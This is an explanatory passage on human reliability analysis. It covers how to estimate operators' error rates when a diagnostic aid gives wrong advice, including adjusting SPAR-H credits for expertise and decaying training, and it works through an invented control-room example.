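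Neither the ratio of error rates nor the odds ratio is sure to hold on a new task. Suppose beginners at an easier task than the radiologists' err 20 percent of the time when the aid is wrong. Applying the radiologists' error-rate ratio of 0.68 gives an estimate of 14 percent for experts, while applying their odds ratio of 0.30 gives 7 percent. When a reduction measured on an easy task is applied to a harder one, the odds ratio gives the higher estimate instead. A cautious analyst can calculate both and use the higher one.

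### No errors in 22 people

Twenty-two AutoCAMS students saw an early wrong diagnosis, then 5 correct ones, then a final wrong one, which none of them followed. An analyst who entered zero as the error estimate would be assuming that such people can never make the error, and the estimate would stay at zero whatever multiplier she applied.

An upper bound shows how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If each student had a probability p of erring, the chance of all 22 getting it right would be (1 − p)^22. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is 12.7 percent, so a true error rate of one in eight is still compatible with a perfect score.

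For a single best figure, a Bayesian estimate combines the data with a starting assumption. A common choice, the Jeffreys prior, amounts to adding half an error and half a correct response:

(0 + 0.5) ÷ (22 + 1) = 2.2%

If we instead assume that every error rate is equally likely, we add one error and one non-error to the data, which gives 1 ÷ 24, or 4.2 percent. The estimate nearly doubles under this assumption because 22 people is such a small sample. It would be better to include the 22 students who saw 20 correct diagnoses after the early failure, since Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the longer run. With 2 errors in 44, the Jeffreys estimate is 5.6 percent and the upper bound is about 14 percent.

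### A credit that depends on the failure and the date

Practice with missed alarms helped students notice missed alarms but did not measurably protect them against wrong diagnoses, either on the same day or in the one-week test. An analyst should therefore give a training credit only for the kinds of failure people practised, and leave the multiplier at 1 for all others.

For the practised kind, the measured ratio of 0.22 is too generous because it comes from a small group of students tested within hours. A figure of 0.5 is about midway between that result and no effect on a logarithmic scale. This is a judgment, and other analysts could defend 0.4 or 0.7.

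The credit then has to shrink with time. If the protection halves at regular intervals, the multiplier moves back towards 1 as follows:

| Time since training | Protection halves every month | Protection halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 month | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 6 months | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Until someone measures the decline, the faster column is the safer one. A year after the course, it leaves no credit at all.

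Researchers have begun to build time into SPAR-H. *A mathematical approach to using the forgetting curve to evaluate experience* (2025) sets the experience and training factor by the time since training, using a curve fitted to experimental data. *Dynamicizing SPAR-H* provides data for calculating the same factor automatically, so that two analysts would get the same answer. Both improve on a single fixed value. But a forgetting curve may be the wrong measure for automation bias, because people can remember how to check an aid and still stop doing it.

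### Expertise and training together

Multiplying a credit for expertise by a credit for training may misstate the reduction in error. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that SPAR-H's factors may not combine by multiplication and may not be independent of one another. When an aid is wrong, the combined reduction depends on how expertise and training work.

In the first of two invented workplaces, expertise improves only people's judgment of what they have checked, as in the earlier example, but training now causes the rise in full checks from 40 to 90 percent. In the second, experts and novices who check fully both accept the wrong advice 10 percent of the time, and anyone who skips part of the check still accepts it. Untrained experts already check fully 85 percent of the time and untrained novices 40 percent, and training again brings both groups to 90 percent.

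| Error rate when the aid is wrong | Expertise improves judgment | Expertise improves checking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained novices | 80% | 64% |
| Untrained experts | 64% | 24% |
| Trained novices | 55% | 19% |
| Trained experts, true rate | 19% | 19% |
| Trained experts, from multiplied credits | 44% | 7% |

In the first workplace, expertise and training strengthen each other because skill helps only people who check, so multiplying the two credits overstates trained experts' error rate. In the second, experts already have the habit that training teaches, so multiplying understates their error rate by a factor of almost three.

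No experiment seems to have compared experts and novices both with and without failure-exposure training, so nobody knows how much the benefits of expertise and training overlap. The studies of briefings suggest some overlap, since instruction helped students but had no measurable effect on professional pilots. If the benefits do overlap, counting both in full would make the error estimate too low, which is more dangerous than making it too high. The cautious course is to count only the larger of the two reductions.

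### A worked estimate

In an invented example, a control-room operator has 15 years of experience and practised with wrong diagnoses a month ago. Her diagnostic aid gives a wrong diagnosis for 2 faults in 100 and raises no alarm for 1 in 100. The analyst wants to know how often the aid and the operator will both fail on the same fault.

For wrong diagnoses, a reasonable starting rate is 43 percent, the share of AutoCAMS students who followed one after a warning but no exposure. Almost all students without an aid diagnosed that fault correctly, so ordinary skill has little to add. The analyst therefore credits expertise with a modest 0.8, weaker than any ratio in the table of measured effects. The training credit after one month is 0.75. Only the stronger credit counts, which gives 0.43 × 0.75, or 32 percent. (Treating the training credit as an odds ratio would give about 36 percent and barely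 change the total.)

The starting rate for missed faults is 80 percent, taken from the first missed alarm in the study by Bahner and colleagues. The operator gets no credit for training because she didn't practise with missed alarms. The credit for expertise lowers the rate to 64 percent.

| | Share of faults on which the aid fails | Operator's error rate | Share of all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
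| Wrong diagnosis | 2% | 32% | 0.64% |
| Missed fault | 1% | 64% | 0.64% |
| Total | 3% | | 1.3% |

Without any credit for experience or training, the total would be 1.7 percent, so together they remove about a quarter of the errors. An analyst using the same experiments could instead take the measured training ratios at face value, apply them to both kinds of failure, multiply by the radiologists' 0.68 and get 0.25 percent, a fifth of the cautious estimate.

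The starting rates affect the total more than the cautious credits do. For wrong diagnoses, rates in the AutoCAMS experiments alone range from 20 to about 74 percent, which gives a total between 0.9 and 1.8 percent. The 80 percent starting rate for missed faults applies only to a first failure. If the operator had already discovered one missed alarm on the job, a starting rate of 22 percent would be more appropriate, and the total would fall to 0.8 percent.

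Analysts often have to borrow a starting error rate from another job. The 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, published by the NRC, calls the result a "derived" error probability. Some professions have no close source. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, so any figure for them comes from mammography, chest X-rays or pathology.

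An employer with a simulator can get a better estimate by testing its own staff with its own aid. If it staged one wrong diagnosis for each of 50 operators and 43 percent followed it, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 14 percentage points either way. That interval is much narrower than the spread between the AutoCAMS experiments.
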